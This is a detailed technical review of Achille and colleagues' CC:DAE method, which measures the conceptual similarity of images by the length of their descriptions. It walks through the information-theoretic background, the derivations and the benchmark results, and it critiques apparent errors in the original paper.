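# Achille and Colleagues on Measuring the Conceptual Similarity of Images by the Length of Their Descriptions

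## What is the paper trying to measure, and why were existing measures not enough?

Two images can show similar things even when their pixels have almost nothing in common. Researchers call this conceptual similarity. People judge it all the time, but they often disagree about it and have found it hard to quantify. In February 2024, Alessandro Achille, Stefano Soatto and four colleagues at AWS AI Labs, part of Amazon Web Services, proposed a way to measure it in a paper on the preprint server arXiv. CVPR, a leading computer vision conference, published the paper the same year. They named their method Complexity-Constrained Descriptive Auto-Encoding, or CC:DAE, and designed it with copyright disputes over images in mind.

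According to his Strands Agents profile, Achille now works at Amazon Web Services on autonomous coding agents, the foundations of machine learning, privacy, and the joint design of hardware and software. His recent theoretical work still uses the mathematics of description length. In *AI Agents as Universal Task Solvers*, Achille and Soatto (2025) relate the time an AI agent can save on a new task to the information its training data share with the solution.

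### Two red cars

*Interpretable Measures of Conceptual Similarity by Complexity-Constrained Descriptive Auto-Encoding*, by Achille, Ver Steeg and colleagues, opens with two photographs. One shows a red Fiat 500, a tiny city car, in an alley. The other shows a red Ferrari in an open space. One person could correctly call the pictures similar, because both show small red Italian cars, and another could correctly call them different, because one car is a sports car and the other is for shopping.

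The paper solves this problem by comparing descriptions of increasing length. A very short one, such as "a red car", fits both pictures equally well. When the descriptions can be a little longer, the best one for the first picture is "Red Fiat 500 car" and the best one for the second is "A Ferrari", and neither fits the other picture. The best shared description of that length is "Italian car brand", which is true of both pictures but not very informative about either. Separate descriptions of that length therefore describe the pictures better than a shared one does. The longer the descriptions must be before this difference appears, the more similar the two images are.

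Achille and colleagues hold that similarity is always relative to a length of description, because any two images that are not identical can be told apart if they are described in enough detail ("the more you look, the more differences you see", as they write). The words "a car" are enough to distinguish a photograph of a Fiat from one of a bowl of soup. Two photographs of the same Fiat, taken a minute apart, would share a description that covered the make, the colour and the alley, and would differ only in some detail like a passing cyclist.

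Length here means coding length, the number of bits needed to write the description in an efficient code, rather than the number of words. An efficient code uses short strings of zeros and ones for common sentences and long strings for rare ones. According to information theory, the best possible code uses about $-\log_2 p$ bits for a sentence with probability $p$, so a sentence with one chance in eight takes three bits, and one with one chance in 1,024 takes ten. A large language model assigns probabilities to sentences, word by word, so it can be used to measure their coding length. By this measure, a short sentence with an odd word in it can be longer than a banal one with twice as many words.

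The method also needs a way to tell how well a description fits an image. It can use a captioning model, which takes an image and assigns probabilities to the texts that might describe it. Given the image of the Fiat, a good captioning model assigns "a small red car" a far higher probability than "a bowl of soup". Fit is then also measured by probability, and both quantities are on the same scale.

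### Three difficulties

This is a complicated way to compare two images, and simpler measures already existed. Achille and colleagues justify the complexity by arguing that every earlier approach has at least one of three problems.

A measure of image similarity that gives every bit of data the same weight will mostly compare random detail, not the structure the images share. The wall in a photograph takes a few words to describe, but the grain of the plaster and the noise of the camera's sensor take up nearly all of the data. In two photographs of the same wall, these details differ almost everywhere.

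There is also no privileged list of properties that matter. The paper's supplement appeals to the "ugly duckling theorem" here, which a small example can illustrate. Given a duckling and two swans, suppose a property is any way of picking out some of the three birds. There are eight such properties, including the one that picks out none of the birds and the one that picks out all of them. The duckling and the first swan share two properties, being in that particular pair and being in the whole group. The two swans also share two, for the same reason. If every property counts equally, a duckling is therefore as similar to a swan as one swan is to another. The swans are more similar to each other only if somebody decides that having a long neck counts for more than, say, being the bird on the left.

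In a concept bottleneck, designers list the concepts by hand and the system must express everything in terms of them. Achille and colleagues don't fix a list, and require only that the description be in natural language and of limited length. They grant that this is also a choice, but argue that some such choice is unavoidable. They defend theirs on the grounds that concepts are human constructs, and that a model trained on a vast body of human text and images averages over many human judgements.

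The remaining difficulty is that any two images differ in some trivial feature. A very simple test can distinguish a picture of a red car from one of a blue car of the same model, yet most people would want a measure of conceptual similarity to put the two close together. The distinguishing feature need not be one that a person could name. In high-dimensional data, a handful of randomly chosen combinations of pixel values is generally enough to separate any two images, though these combinations have no meaning. How easily two images can be distinguished is therefore a poor guide to how much they have in common.

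### Why telling apart differs from describing

That last point is Achille and colleagues' main complaint against CLIP, a model that OpenAI released in 2021 and that many people use to compare images. CLIP has two networks, one that turns an image into a long list of numbers and one that turns a piece of text into a list of the same length. It is a contrastive model, which means that training adjusts the networks so that each image's list lies close to the list for its own caption and far from the lists for the captions of other images in the same batch. To compare two images, people can then run both through the image network and measure the angle between the resulting lists.

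CLIP is trained to match each image in a batch with its caption, so it learns features that distinguish the images from one another. If a batch holds one car, one dog and one beach, the word "car" is enough to match the first image with its caption, and the network doesn't need to record that the car stands in an alley or what is parked behind it. If every image in the batch shows a car, the car's presence is useless for matching, although it is still the first thing anyone would mention in describing any of the pictures. A captioning model has to give "car" a high probability in both cases, because the word belongs in the description whether or not it distinguishes the picture from the others. Achille and colleagues conclude that CLIP's features are a poor fit for measuring what two images share, and they cite earlier work that found contrastive models surprisingly weak at relationships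 between the things in a scene.

The contrast is probably less sharp than this suggests. A large, varied batch will contain several red cars, so the network has to pick up the make or the setting to tell them apart. People also write the captions, so CLIP learns something of what humans find worth mentioning. The argument still gives reason to expect that CLIP will match human judgements less well than a describing model, and the paper later tests this on benchmarks.

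Achille and colleagues also make a weaker criticism of contrastive models, which is that their choice of important properties comes from the pairing of images with text or from image distortions programmed by their designers. But what a captioning model treats as important also depends on its training data. The advantage of CC:DAE here is practical, since a user can prompt the captioning model to focus on different properties, for instance by asking it to describe only style.

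CC:DAE tries to avoid trivial differences by finding the best descriptions of each image independently and only then testing them on the other image. It never searches for whatever separates the pair. This helps a great deal with meaningless features, since no good caption mentions them, but it helps less with the example of the two cars. The paper's example of an optimal short description is "a red car", and a blue Ferrari would already begin to differ from a red one at that description, which is roughly the outcome the authors wanted to avoid. How much harm this does depends on how badly "a red car" fits a picture of a blue one, and on whether the captioning model tends to put colour before make.

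### Why shared information is mostly noise

An older family of measures counts the information that two images share, not how easily they can be told apart. The standard one is the Normalized Compression Distance (NCD), which is based on Kolmogorov complexity. The Kolmogorov complexity $K(x)$ of a piece of data $x$ is the length of the shortest computer program that outputs $x$. A plain grey square has low complexity because a line of code can draw it, while television static has high complexity because there is no shorter way to specify it than to list its dots.

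Kolmogorov's measure is appealing because it is a property of the image itself. Soatto, in *Intelligence isn't about parameter count. It's about time*, contrasts it with Claude Shannon's better-known measure of information, which is a property of the probability distribution behind the data. A single sample could have come from infinitely many distributions, so Shannon's measure has no definite value for one image. Kolmogorov's measure gives a definite value for a single image without requiring a list of important properties.

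Write $K(xy)$ for the length of the shortest program that outputs both images. Then

$$\mathrm{NCD}(x,y)=\frac{K(xy)-\min\{K(x),K(y)\}}{\max\{K(x),K(y)\}}$$

The numerator is the length of the extra program needed to produce the more complex image from the simpler one. If the images are the same, the extra program is almost empty and the distance is close to 0. If they have nothing in common, the program for both is as long as the two separate programs together, and the distance is close to 1. Nobody can compute $K$ exactly, so in practice people approximate it by the size of the file after good compression.

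Achille and colleagues show that this breaks down under even slight noise. Start with a simple image $s$ that consists of $D$ bits, and make two copies. In each copy, flip every bit with some small probability $p$, independently. The result is two noisy versions of one picture, much like two photographs in quick succession. To specify which bits flipped in one copy takes $D \cdot H(p)$ bits, where $H(p)$ is the entropy of the noise, meaning its unpredictability per bit. The shortest program for one copy has to contain the picture and its noise, so its length is about $K(s)+D \cdot H(p)$. The shortest program for both copies contains the picture once and the noise twice, which comes to $K(s)+2D \cdot H(p)$. Putting these into the formula gives

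$$\mathrm{NCD}(x,y)\approx\frac{D \cdot H(p)}{K(s)+D \cdot H(p)}\approx 1-\frac{K(s)}{D \cdot H(p)}$$

where the last step holds once the noise far outweighs the picture. As the resolution $D$ grows, the noise grows with it, while a simple picture takes hardly more code to draw large than small. The fraction on the right shrinks to nothing and the distance climbs to its maximum of 1.

The distance rises quickly with image size. Suppose the picture takes 10,000 bits to describe and one bit in a hundred flips, which makes $H(p)$ about 0.08. The distance between the two copies is then about 0.45 for an image of 100,000 bits, 0.89 for a million bits, and 0.99 for ten million, even though the copies share the same picture in every case.

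The authors also tested NCD on actual image files. They laid one ink print over two different paper textures and compressed the results with JPEG XL, the strongest lossless image compressor they tested. A person would see the same print on two sheets of paper, but the NCD between the images was 97.1%, and it rose steeply with resolution. JPEG XL cannot compress two images jointly, so the authors estimated the joint size by assuming that the two files have only the print in common. The textures were in fact somewhat correlated, which an ideal compressor could have exploited, so the exact figure deserves less weight than the trend. A better compressor would not fix the measure, because the calculation above already assumes a perfect one.

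Psychologists had also proposed program length as a measure of similarity, but for a different reason. In *Representational Distortion, Similarity and the Universal Law of Generalization*, Chater and Hahn objected that theories of similarity cover only narrow kinds of mental representation. Geometric theories treat objects as points in a space, and set-theoretic theories treat them as sets of features. Chater and Hahn proposed to define the similarity of two representations by how much distortion it takes to turn one into the other, measured by Kolmogorov complexity. Both older kinds of theory are special cases of this definition. From it they also derived the Universal Law of Generalization, which states that people's readiness to treat two stimuli alike falls off exponentially with the psychological distance between them.

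Achille and colleagues do not cite this work, but its measure is closely related to the NCD, whose numerator also estimates how much information it takes to turn one thing into another. Noise would cause the same problem if the measure were applied to raw pixels. It may not cause that problem for mental representations, if perception has already discarded details such as the grain of the paper, but then the main task is to explain what perception keeps.

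Lossy compression is one way to discard the grain automatically. Achille and colleagues accept that neural networks with a limited capacity for storing an image can separate some of its meaning from its noise. But they credit most of that success to assumptions built into the networks' architecture, and see no general reason why compression alone should keep what people care about. Kolmogorov proposed separating structure from noise by limiting the length of the program and seeing how well the data can be reproduced within that limit. CC:DAE also limits length, but uses sentences instead of programs.

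## How is the distance between two images defined and computed?

CC:DAE needs two numbers for every text $h$ that might describe an image $x$. One is the coding length, $\ell(h)=-\log_2 p_{\text{code}}(h)$, where $p_{\text{code}}$ models the probability of each text. The other is the reconstruction loss, $\ell(x|h)=-\log_2 p(x|h)$, which measures how badly the description fits. It equals the number of bits that someone who knows the description would still need to reproduce the image exactly. A text-to-image model, such as a diffusion model, can supply $p(x|h)$.

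The best description is the one with the lowest loss among those that fit within a complexity budget $C$:

$$h_x^*(C)=\arg\min_{h}\ \ell(x|h)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \ell(h)\le C$$

A larger budget lets in more descriptions, so the lowest loss can fall as $C$ grows but can never rise.

### Swapping the descriptions

Let $h_1$ and $h_2$ be the best descriptions of images $x_1$ and $x_2$ at the same budget. The distance comes from giving each image the other's description and measuring how much worse it fits. For the first image, the extra loss is

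$$\Delta_{2\to1}(C)=\ell(x_1|h_2)-\ell(x_1|h_1)$$

and $\Delta_{1\to2}(C)$ is the same with the images exchanged. The conceptual distance is the average of the two:

$$d(C)=\tfrac12\big(\Delta_{2\to1}(C)+\Delta_{1\to2}(C)\big)$$

Neither part can be negative, because $h_1$ is the best fit to the first image within a budget that also allows $h_2$. Achille and colleagues print the two terms of $\Delta$ in the opposite order in both the preprint and the CVPR paper, which would make every distance zero or negative. This must be a slip, since their text describes a distance that starts at zero and grows.

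The two one-way parts of the distance can be unequal. Suppose one picture shows a red car and the other a red car with a dog beside it. "A red car" is incomplete for the second picture, but "a red car and a dog" is false of the first, and a false description will usually be penalized more than an incomplete one. Achille and colleagues suggest using the one-way parts to measure to what extent one work contains another.

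The result is a curve, with a distance for each budget. When a single number is needed, the paper takes the area under the curve up to a chosen maximum:

$$A=\int_0^{C_{\max}} d(C)\,dC$$

A small area means that the images are similar.

### An example with invented numbers

The numbers below are made up to show the arithmetic. There are three images (a Ferrari, a Fiat and a dog) and only five possible descriptions. All values are in bits.

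| Description | Coding length | Loss, Ferrari | Loss, Fiat | Loss, dog |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "a car" | 4 | 100 | 100 | 130 |
| "a dog" | 4 | 130 | 130 | 90 |
| "a small red Italian car" | 10 | 90 | 90 | 130 |
| "a Ferrari" | 12 | 80 | 97 | 130 |
| "a Fiat 500" | 12 | 97 | 80 | 130 |

Below 4 bits there is no description to use, so the distance counts as zero. The best description of both the Ferrari and the Fiat is "a car" from 4 to 10 bits and "a small red Italian car" from 10 to 12 bits. Swapping identical descriptions doesn't change the loss, so the distance is still zero. From 12 bits onwards, each car's best description is its own name. The Ferrari's loss is 80 under "a Ferrari" and 97 under "a Fiat 500", a difference of 17, and the Fiat's losses under the two names also differ by 17. The distance is therefore 17 from 12 bits onwards, and the area up to a budget of 20 is $8\times17=136$.

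The distance between the Ferrari and the dog is positive as soon as the descriptions are long enough to have any content. From 4 to 10 bits, swapping "a car" and "a dog" means the Ferrari takes 30 more bits to encode and the dog 40 more, so the distance is the average, 35. It rises to 40 between 10 and 12 bits, and to 45 after that, because the Ferrari's own description keeps improving. The area is $6\times35+2\times40+8\times45=650$, nearly five times as large as for the two cars.

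The distances depend on the choice of $C_{\max}$. If it were 12 bits, the two cars would be at distance zero and the Ferrari and the dog at 290. If it were very large and the descriptions stopped improving, the ratio between the two areas would shrink towards 45 to 17. Achille and colleagues use a fairly small maximum, on the hypothesis that people's sense of similarity depends on how quickly the curve rises rather than on its final height.

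### From one description to many

Real language has far more than five descriptions, and no practical search can go through all of them. Sentences are also discrete, so the usual method of improving a solution by small steps doesn't apply. Achille and colleagues therefore replace the single best description with a probability distribution $q$ over descriptions. They look for the $q$ with the lowest average loss, subject to

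$$\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p_{\text{code}})=\sum_h q(h)\log_2\frac{q(h)}{p_{\text{code}}(h)}\le C$$

The quantity on the left is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one distribution departs from another. Here it is roughly the number of bits needed to send a random description drawn from $q$ to someone who knows only $p_{\text{code}}$. If $q$ puts all its weight on one description, the divergence equals that description's coding length. At a budget of zero, $q$ must equal $p_{\text{code}}$ for every image, so all distances start at zero.

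The conceptual distance keeps its form, with average losses in place of single ones:

$$\Delta_{2\to1}(C)=\mathbb{E}_{h\sim q_2}[\ell(x_1|h)]-\mathbb{E}_{h\sim q_1}[\ell(x_1|h)]$$

This change can alter the answer. In the invented example, a distribution that gives "a Ferrari" three quarters of the weight and "a car" one quarter has an average loss of 85 and uses about 9.2 bits. Both figures are lower than those for "a small red Italian car", which has a loss of 90 and needs 10 bits. The Ferrari and the Fiat therefore begin to separate before 12 bits, and the curve rises smoothly instead of in steps.

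The advantage is that the best distribution has a simple formula. Minimising the average loss plus a penalty on the KL divergence gives

$$q_x(h)=\frac{1}{Z_\lambda}\,p_{\text{code}}(h)\,p(x|h)^{\lambda}$$

where $Z_\lambda$ makes the probabilities add up to one. The number $\lambda$ sets how much fit counts against brevity. At $\lambda=0$ the image has no influence and $q$ is just $p_{\text{code}}$. As $\lambda$ grows, the weight moves to the descriptions that fit best, however long they are. Each value of $\lambda$ corresponds to some budget, and there is no need to work out which $\lambda$ belongs to a given $C$. Achille and colleagues take 200 values of $\lambda$ from 0 to 100, calculate the loss and the budget at each one, and interpolate to get the curve.

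### Sampled captions in place of an image generator

It is still impossible to list every description, so the authors estimate the averages from a sample. For the benchmarks they draw 20 descriptions from each of the two images, each 20 tokens long (a token is a word or part of a word), and use all 40 for both images. If $\pi$ is the distribution from which the sample comes, description $h_i$ gets the weight

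$$\alpha_i\propto\frac{p_{\text{code}}(h_i)}{\pi(h_i)}\,p(x|h_i)^{\lambda}$$

and the weights are scaled to add up to one. The average loss is then the weighted average over the sample. Dividing by $\pi(h_i)$ corrects for the fact that some descriptions are more likely than others to be in the sample. Statisticians call this importance sampling. The paper calls the estimate unbiased, but scaling the weights in this way introduces a small bias, which disappears only as the sample grows.

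The formula also asks for $p(x|h)$, the probability of an image given a text, and a captioning model supplies the reverse, $p(h|x)$. Bayes' rule connects them:

$$p(x|h)=\frac{p(h|x)\,p(x)}{p(h)}$$

The probability of the image itself, $p(x)$, is very hard to estimate. Fortunately it is the same for every description of that image, so it cancels when one loss is subtracted from another. That leaves $p(h)$, which is how probable the description is across all images. Achille and colleagues approximate it by averaging over just the two images being compared:

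$$p(h)\approx\tfrac12 p(h|x_1)+\tfrac12 p(h|x_2)$$

This shortcut requires no extra computation, but it weakens the claim that CC:DAE never searches for differences between the two images. With this approximation, the loss of the first image depends only on the ratio of $p(h|x_1)$ to $p(h|x_2)$. A caption that suits both images equally well gets no advantage, however accurate it is, and the caption that most favours the first image over the second scores best. At large $\lambda$, the weights therefore move towards the captions that best distinguish the two images. The problem is limited because the model produced every candidate caption for one of the images, which still excludes meaningless combinations of pixels.

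A large language model is the natural choice for $p_{\text{code}}$, and the authors use LLaMA-13B for their illustrations. For the benchmarks, they set $p_{\text{code}}$ equal to $\pi$, the average of the two caption distributions, which makes the estimates steadier. "Coding length" then measures how narrowly the weights pick out some of the 40 sampled captions, not length in ordinary English, and it can't exceed $\log_2 40$, or about 5.3 bits.

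The illustrations, such as the plot of the two cars, need longer and more varied captions. LLaVA, the captioning model in the image experiments, tended to invent details in long captions, so Achille and colleagues had it write short statements, 40 for each image and 40 more that suited both, and combined these into longer and longer descriptions. They used CLIP to choose which combinations to keep, because scoring them all with LLaVA would have taken a lot of computation. The distance itself doesn't use CLIP. The plots show the single best description at each budget, since a distribution over sentences is hard to draw.

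### The link to an earlier method

One point on the curve nearly reproduces a method that four of the six authors had published the year before. Suppose $\lambda=1$ and $p_{\text{code}}(h)=p(h)$, which the benchmark settings guarantee because both are the same average. The formula for $q$ then gives $p(h|x)$, the captioning model's own distribution. Write $P_1$ and $P_2$ for the caption distributions of the two images. Putting them into the distance, $p(h)$ cancels and what remains is

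$$d=\tfrac12\big(\mathrm{KL}(P_1\|P_2)+\mathrm{KL}(P_2\|P_1)\big)$$

So at this setting, two images are close if the model would caption them in much the same way.

Liu, Trager and colleagues (2023), in *Meaning Representations from Trajectories in Autoregressive Models*, had started from a different idea. They represented the meaning of a sentence by the probabilities that a language model gives to its possible continuations, which they call trajectories. Two sentences have similar meanings if the same continuations are about equally likely after both. For inputs $u$ and $v$, their distance is

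$$d_{\text{traj}}(u,v)=\mathbb{E}_{t}\,\big|\log M_u(t)-\log M_v(t)\big|$$

where half of the continuations $t$ come from $u$ and half from $v$. The score $M_u(t)$ is the probability of $t$ after $u$, raised to the power $1/m$ for a continuation of $m$ tokens, so that long continuations don't get lower scores just for being long. The same formula works for images if the model can continue an image with text, and the continuation is then a caption.

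Unlike the KL formula, this one divides by length and takes an absolute value. If all continuations are equally long, dividing by length changes only the scale. The absolute value matters when a continuation drawn from $u$ is more likely after $v$, because it adds such cases, whereas the KL formula subtracts them. This seems to make little difference for images. When Liu and colleagues tried a symmetric KL divergence on rescaled scores, its correlation with human ratings of image pairs was 80.9 on a scale where 100 is perfect, against 81.0 for the absolute value. On some sentence benchmarks, the absolute value did better by up to three points.

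The older method also differs from CC:DAE because $\lambda=1$ generally corresponds to a different budget for each image, while CC:DAE compares descriptions at the same budget. Achille and colleagues call the older method a special case of CC:DAE in the preprint and, more accurately, "a variant of a special case" in the CVPR version.

### Why the descriptions are in language

Kolmogorov's attempt to separate structure from noise by limiting program length dates from the early 1970s. His structure function, in the form that Achille and colleagues use, is

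$$\beta_x(C)=\min_{|h|\le C}\,-\log_2 p_h(x)$$

where $h$ is a program that computes a probability distribution $p_h$, and $|h|$ is its length. It gives the lowest reconstruction loss at each budget.

Vereshchagin and Vitányi illustrate the aim in *Kolmogorov's Structure Functions and Model Selection* with a picture of rain sent over a slow connection. The sender can transmit that the picture shows rain and let the receiver place the drops at random. This loses nothing that matters, because the exact positions of the drops are noise.

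The noisy million-bit picture used earlier to test the Normalized Compression Distance shows how the curve should behave. Its clean version took 10,000 bits to describe. With no description, the loss is a million bits. A program of about 10,000 bits that draws the clean picture and specifies the noise rate cuts the loss to about 80,000 bits. After that, a longer program can only record which bits flipped, and each extra bit saves just one bit of loss, so the total of program length and loss stays at its minimum of about 90,000 bits. The shortest program that reaches this minimum is called the minimal sufficient statistic, and it was supposed to contain all of the structure and none of the noise.

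Gács, Tromp and Vitányi showed in *Algorithmic Statistics* that a much shorter program does equally well. In this example, it would define the collection of strings that programs of at most 90,000 bits can output. Apart from a fixed piece of code, this needs only the number 90,000, which takes a few dozen bits at most. Picking the image out of that collection takes slightly under 90,000 bits, so the total is again at its minimum. But this program doesn't describe what the picture shows, and it is the same for every image of equal Kolmogorov complexity. By the same reasoning, the first million digits of pi have the same "structure" as many strings of about twenty bits, since all of them take equally little code to produce.

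That proof allows programs that list the members of a collection without ever indicating that the list is complete. If programs have to finish, more interesting curves are possible, and Vereshchagin and Vitányi prove that nearly every shape occurs for some data. However, Gács and colleagues show that data with a complicated minimal sufficient statistic must contain a lot of information about the halting problem, the question of which programs eventually stop. No program can answer that question in general. Such data are also very improbable under any distribution that a computer can calculate. Epstein (2024) argues in *On Kolmogorov Structure Functions* that they never occur in nature, though his argument relies on a postulate about the physical world. He concludes that separating a model from noise "requires substantial limitations" on the models allowed.

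### One description that fits everything

Achille and colleagues generalise this into a theorem. If the class of descriptions is expressive enough, they say, all images have the same structure and the conceptual distance between any two of them is zero. Their proof sketch imagines a single description, $h_{\text{search}}$, which amounts to an instruction to go through all descriptions in order of length, test each one on the image, and use whichever gives the smallest total of length and loss. Only finitely many need testing, because a description longer than the best total so far cannot win. The loss under $h_{\text{search}}$ is then

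$$\ell(x|h_{\text{search}})=\min_h\big[\ell(h)+\ell(x|h)\big]$$

which is already the best total that any description can achieve. Apart from its own fixed length, $h_{\text{search}}$ is therefore as good as the best description of every image. It is the minimal sufficient statistic of all of them at once, and so they all have the same structure.

The last step, from the same structure to zero distance, is less secure. A minimal sufficient statistic minimises the total of length and loss, but the conceptual distance uses the description with the lowest loss under the budget. Once the budget exceeds the length of $h_{\text{search}}$, a description can also store some bits of the particular image. Gács and colleagues show that with programs, $d$ extra bits generally lower the loss by about $d$. The total doesn't improve, but $h_{\text{search}}$ no longer has the lowest loss under the budget.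 A description that stores bits of one image will usually fit another image badly, so the distance can be well above zero. The argument therefore gives zero distance between images when their minimal sufficient statistics are compared, but it doesn't show that the distance as defined is zero at every $C$.

There is still a reason to restrict the descriptions. In the example of the noisy picture, 10,000 extra bits could store the clean picture or 10,000 bits of noise, and either would lower the loss by about the same amount. With unrestricted programs, the definition gives no reason to prefer the description that stores the picture, so a distance above zero might not reflect a conceptual difference.

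An ordinary captioning model or image generator avoids the problem because it can't carry out the search procedure. Using English is not quite enough by itself, since anyone can write out the procedure in English. The theorem is about what the model can do with a description as much as about the language the description is written in.

Limiting computing time is another way to rule out the exhaustive search. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) considers programs that run within a fixed time and finds the one that minimizes the combined length of the program and the remaining data. It defines "epiplexity" as the length of that program. Pure noise has almost none, because a very simple program describes it as well as possible. This definition doesn't rely on human language, but someone still has to choose the time limit, and it applies to a source of data rather than a single image.

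## How well does the measure match human judgement, and what does it explain?

In 2024, Achille and colleagues tested CC:DAE by checking whether it ranks pairs of items by similarity in the same order as people do. They measured agreement with the Spearman correlation, which compares two rankings and ignores the size of the gaps between scores. They multiplied it by 100, so 100 means perfect agreement and 0 means none. They used LLaMA-13B, a language model from Meta, to describe sentences and LLaVA to describe images. Both models date from 2023 and are far behind current ones, so the scores are best compared with those of other methods from that time.

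| Method | Sentence pairs (average of seven sets) | Image pairs | Image and text |
|---|---|---|---|
| CC:DAE | 67.3 | 81.44 | 67.71 |
| Trajectories method | 65.3 | 81.47 | 67.63 |
| CLIP | 67.0 | 72.08 | 64.60 |
| Conditional likelihood | 45.6 | – | 29.46 |
| SimCSE-BERT | 76.3 | – | – |

Achille and colleagues developed the trajectories method earlier, and it corresponds roughly to a single point on the CC:DAE curve. Conditional likelihood is the probability the model assigns to one item given the other. SimCSE-BERT is a small language model that turns sentences into lists of numbers for comparison. The CLIP row combines results from different versions of CLIP.

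### Sentences

For sentences, a "description" is a continuation, and the distance depends on how well each sentence's continuations fit the other sentence. CC:DAE beat the trajectories method on six of the seven sets and tied on the seventh. Its average gain of two points is larger than the gain the trajectories method gets from a much bigger model, LLaMA-33B, with which Liu and colleagues reached 66.6. Achille and colleagues credit the gain to using many complexity budgets, though the two formulas also differ in smaller ways.

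Achille and colleagues also claim to beat every method that had not been explicitly trained on human similarity scores. The 76.3 for SimCSE-BERT contradicts this. Gao, Yao and Chen (2021) obtained that score in *SimCSE* without any human labels. They ran each of a million Wikipedia sentences through the network twice, with different random parts of the network switched off each time. They trained the network to place the two results close together and far from the results for other sentences. This is contrastive training, which Achille and colleagues criticise in CLIP. Their table does support the narrower claim that CC:DAE, applied to LLaMA without further training, matches human judgement better than the other methods they tried on that model.

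SimCSE-BERT's lead is also clearer than the table suggests, because six of its seven scores are in the wrong columns. Achille and colleagues appear to have copied the mistake from Liu and colleagues. *MCSE* (2022) prints the same scores under the right headings. On STS-B, for example, the correct score is 76.9, not 68.4, so CC:DAE, at 72.3, loses there instead of winning. With the columns corrected, SimCSE-BERT wins on six sets. CC:DAE wins only on SICK-R (74.3 to 72.2), a set designed to test how a sentence's meaning depends on the way its words combine.

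### Images

The image test comes from *Crisscrossed Captions* by Parekh, Baldridge and colleagues (2020), who took everyday photographs that already had five captions each and picked pairs whose captions were alike. This gave them many pairs that look different but show similar things. Five raters scored each pair from 0 to 5, and the final score was their average. The result is a good test of conceptual similarity for ordinary photographs, but it includes no paintings or images from copyright disputes.

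CC:DAE scored more than nine points higher than CLIP here. The comparison is fair to CLIP because it uses 72.08, the best score from the four CLIP set-ups that Liu and colleagues had tried. The usual way of using the same network, which is to compare the lists of numbers that it matches with text, scored only 66.95.

Achille and colleagues say that CC:DAE outperforms all earlier zero-shot methods on this test, those with no training on human similarity scores. In their own table, the trajectories method scores slightly higher, at 81.47 against 81.44. Liu and colleagues used a sample of 1,000 pairs, and Achille and colleagues, who reprint those results, presumably used the same one. With 1,000 pairs, chance alone would shift a score of this size by about a point, so a gap this small means nothing. But the tie matters for the theory, because it suggests that the advantage over CLIP on images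 comes from comparing captions. Measuring the distance at many budgets added nothing to the score.

The result also doesn't cleanly separate the effect of describing images from the effect of contrastive training. LLaVA is a much larger model than CLIP, and it takes in images through a CLIP image network. CLIP's internal features must therefore hold enough information for LLaVA's higher score. CLIP's lower score may come at least as much from reducing each image to one short list of numbers as from its contrastive training.

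The lead over CLIP is smaller when one item is an image and the other a caption, and it depends on a prompt. Without that prompt, the trajectories method scored 57.14, below CLIP's 64.60. Liu and colleagues added an "alignment prompt", which makes the text that LLaVA generates from images and from captions more alike, and the score rose to 67.63. CC:DAE scored 67.71 with the same prompt.

### Small changes to a caption

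The paper's supplement adds a harder test, SugarCrepe. Each item has an image and two captions, one correct and the other wrong in a single detail. If the picture shows a red car and a white dog, the wrong caption in a "swap attribute" item might be "a white car and a red dog". CC:DAE picks the caption with the smaller conceptual distance from the image. For this test it used only 10 descriptions per input, each up to 10 tokens long. The scores are percentages of correct choices, and guessing would give 50.

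| Task | Best contrastive model | Conditional likelihood | CC:DAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace object | 96.9 | 78.8 | 91.0 |
| Replace attribute | 88.1 | 77.7 | 82.1 |
| Replace relation | 74.8 | 73.3 | 82.2 |
| Swap object | 65.0 | 77.6 | 73.6 |
| Swap attribute | 74.9 | 86.0 | 78.8 |
| Add object | 93.1 | 36.2 | 77.0 |
| Add attribute | 86.1 | 76.2 | 86.0 |

CC:DAE beats the best contrastive model on three tasks and practically ties on "add attribute", and the authors count all four in their "4 out of 7". It loses clearly when the wrong caption replaces an object, replaces an attribute or adds an object. Its three wins are on tasks about how things in a scene relate to each other, where the authors had expected contrastive models to be weak.

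On both swap tasks, however, plain conditional likelihood does even better than CC:DAE, by 4 points on objects and 7 on attributes, so CC:DAE doesn't use all the information LLaVA has about which caption is right. But CC:DAE is more consistent. Its worst score is 73.6, while conditional likelihood does worse than guessing when the wrong caption adds an object.

### The choice of budget

Achille and colleagues found that agreement with people falls significantly when the complexity budget is large. The area under the curve agreed with people better than the distance at a single budget on 11 of 16 tasks, and it made the results less sensitive to the exact choice of budget.

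Achille and colleagues explain the fall by saying that long descriptions always reveal differences, including meaningless ones. That fits the theory, but the fall may also be partly sampling noise. In the benchmark settings, a larger budget only concentrates the weight on fewer of the 40 sampled captions, so at the top of the range one odd caption can determine the distance. A run with several hundred captions per pair would help test this.

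Achille and colleagues call the best maximum "relatively small" but don't give its value or say how they chose it. If they chose the value whose results best matched the raters' scores, they partly tuned the method on those scores.

### What the captions explain

The interpretability promised in the paper's title comes from captions. Those that fit both images show what the images have in common, and those that fit only one show how they differ. For the Fiat and the Ferrari, the shared captions grow from "Italian car brand" to "Single red car, italian car brand" as the budget rises. A user who disagrees with the distance can read the captions and see whether the method missed something or gave weight to something irrelevant.

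This explains a comparison, but the output doesn't show why LLaVA assigned a caption a high probability or which parts of the network were responsible. Researchers who use "interpretability" to mean the study of a network's internal workings would learn little from it.

The formal definition of a shared caption also has a flaw. The paper says that shared captions are those with high probability under

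$$q_\cap=\tfrac12 q_1+\tfrac12 q_2$$

where $q_1$ and $q_2$ are the distributions of best descriptions for the two images. But this is a mixture, and captions that suit only one image can score well in it. If "a Ferrari" has probability 0.8 for one image and 0 for the other, the mixture gives it 0.4, which may be more than any truly shared caption gets. The paper defines the unique captions as those likely under $q_1$ but not under $q_\cap$. Strictly, there can't be any, since $q_\cap$ is always at least half of $q_1$.

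Achille and colleagues avoided this problem in their figures by having LLaVA average each word's log probabilities for the two images when generating the shared captions. A word therefore scores well only if it is likely for both images.

Another difficulty is that the figures don't show the calculation behind the benchmark scores. They use coding lengths from LLaMA-13B, which the benchmarks don't, and show one assembled description per budget instead of a weighted set of 40 captions. Because the authors used CLIP to choose those descriptions, they may leave out details that CLIP overlooks.

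Achille and colleagues acknowledge that coding lengths from a language model give more interpretable results, while the benchmark setting scores better. But they don't report a benchmark score for the more interpretable version or publish explanations from the benchmarked one. Printing the 40 captions with their weights would give a faithful but probably untidy account of a benchmark distance. They also don't test whether the captions help people understand or predict the method's judgements.

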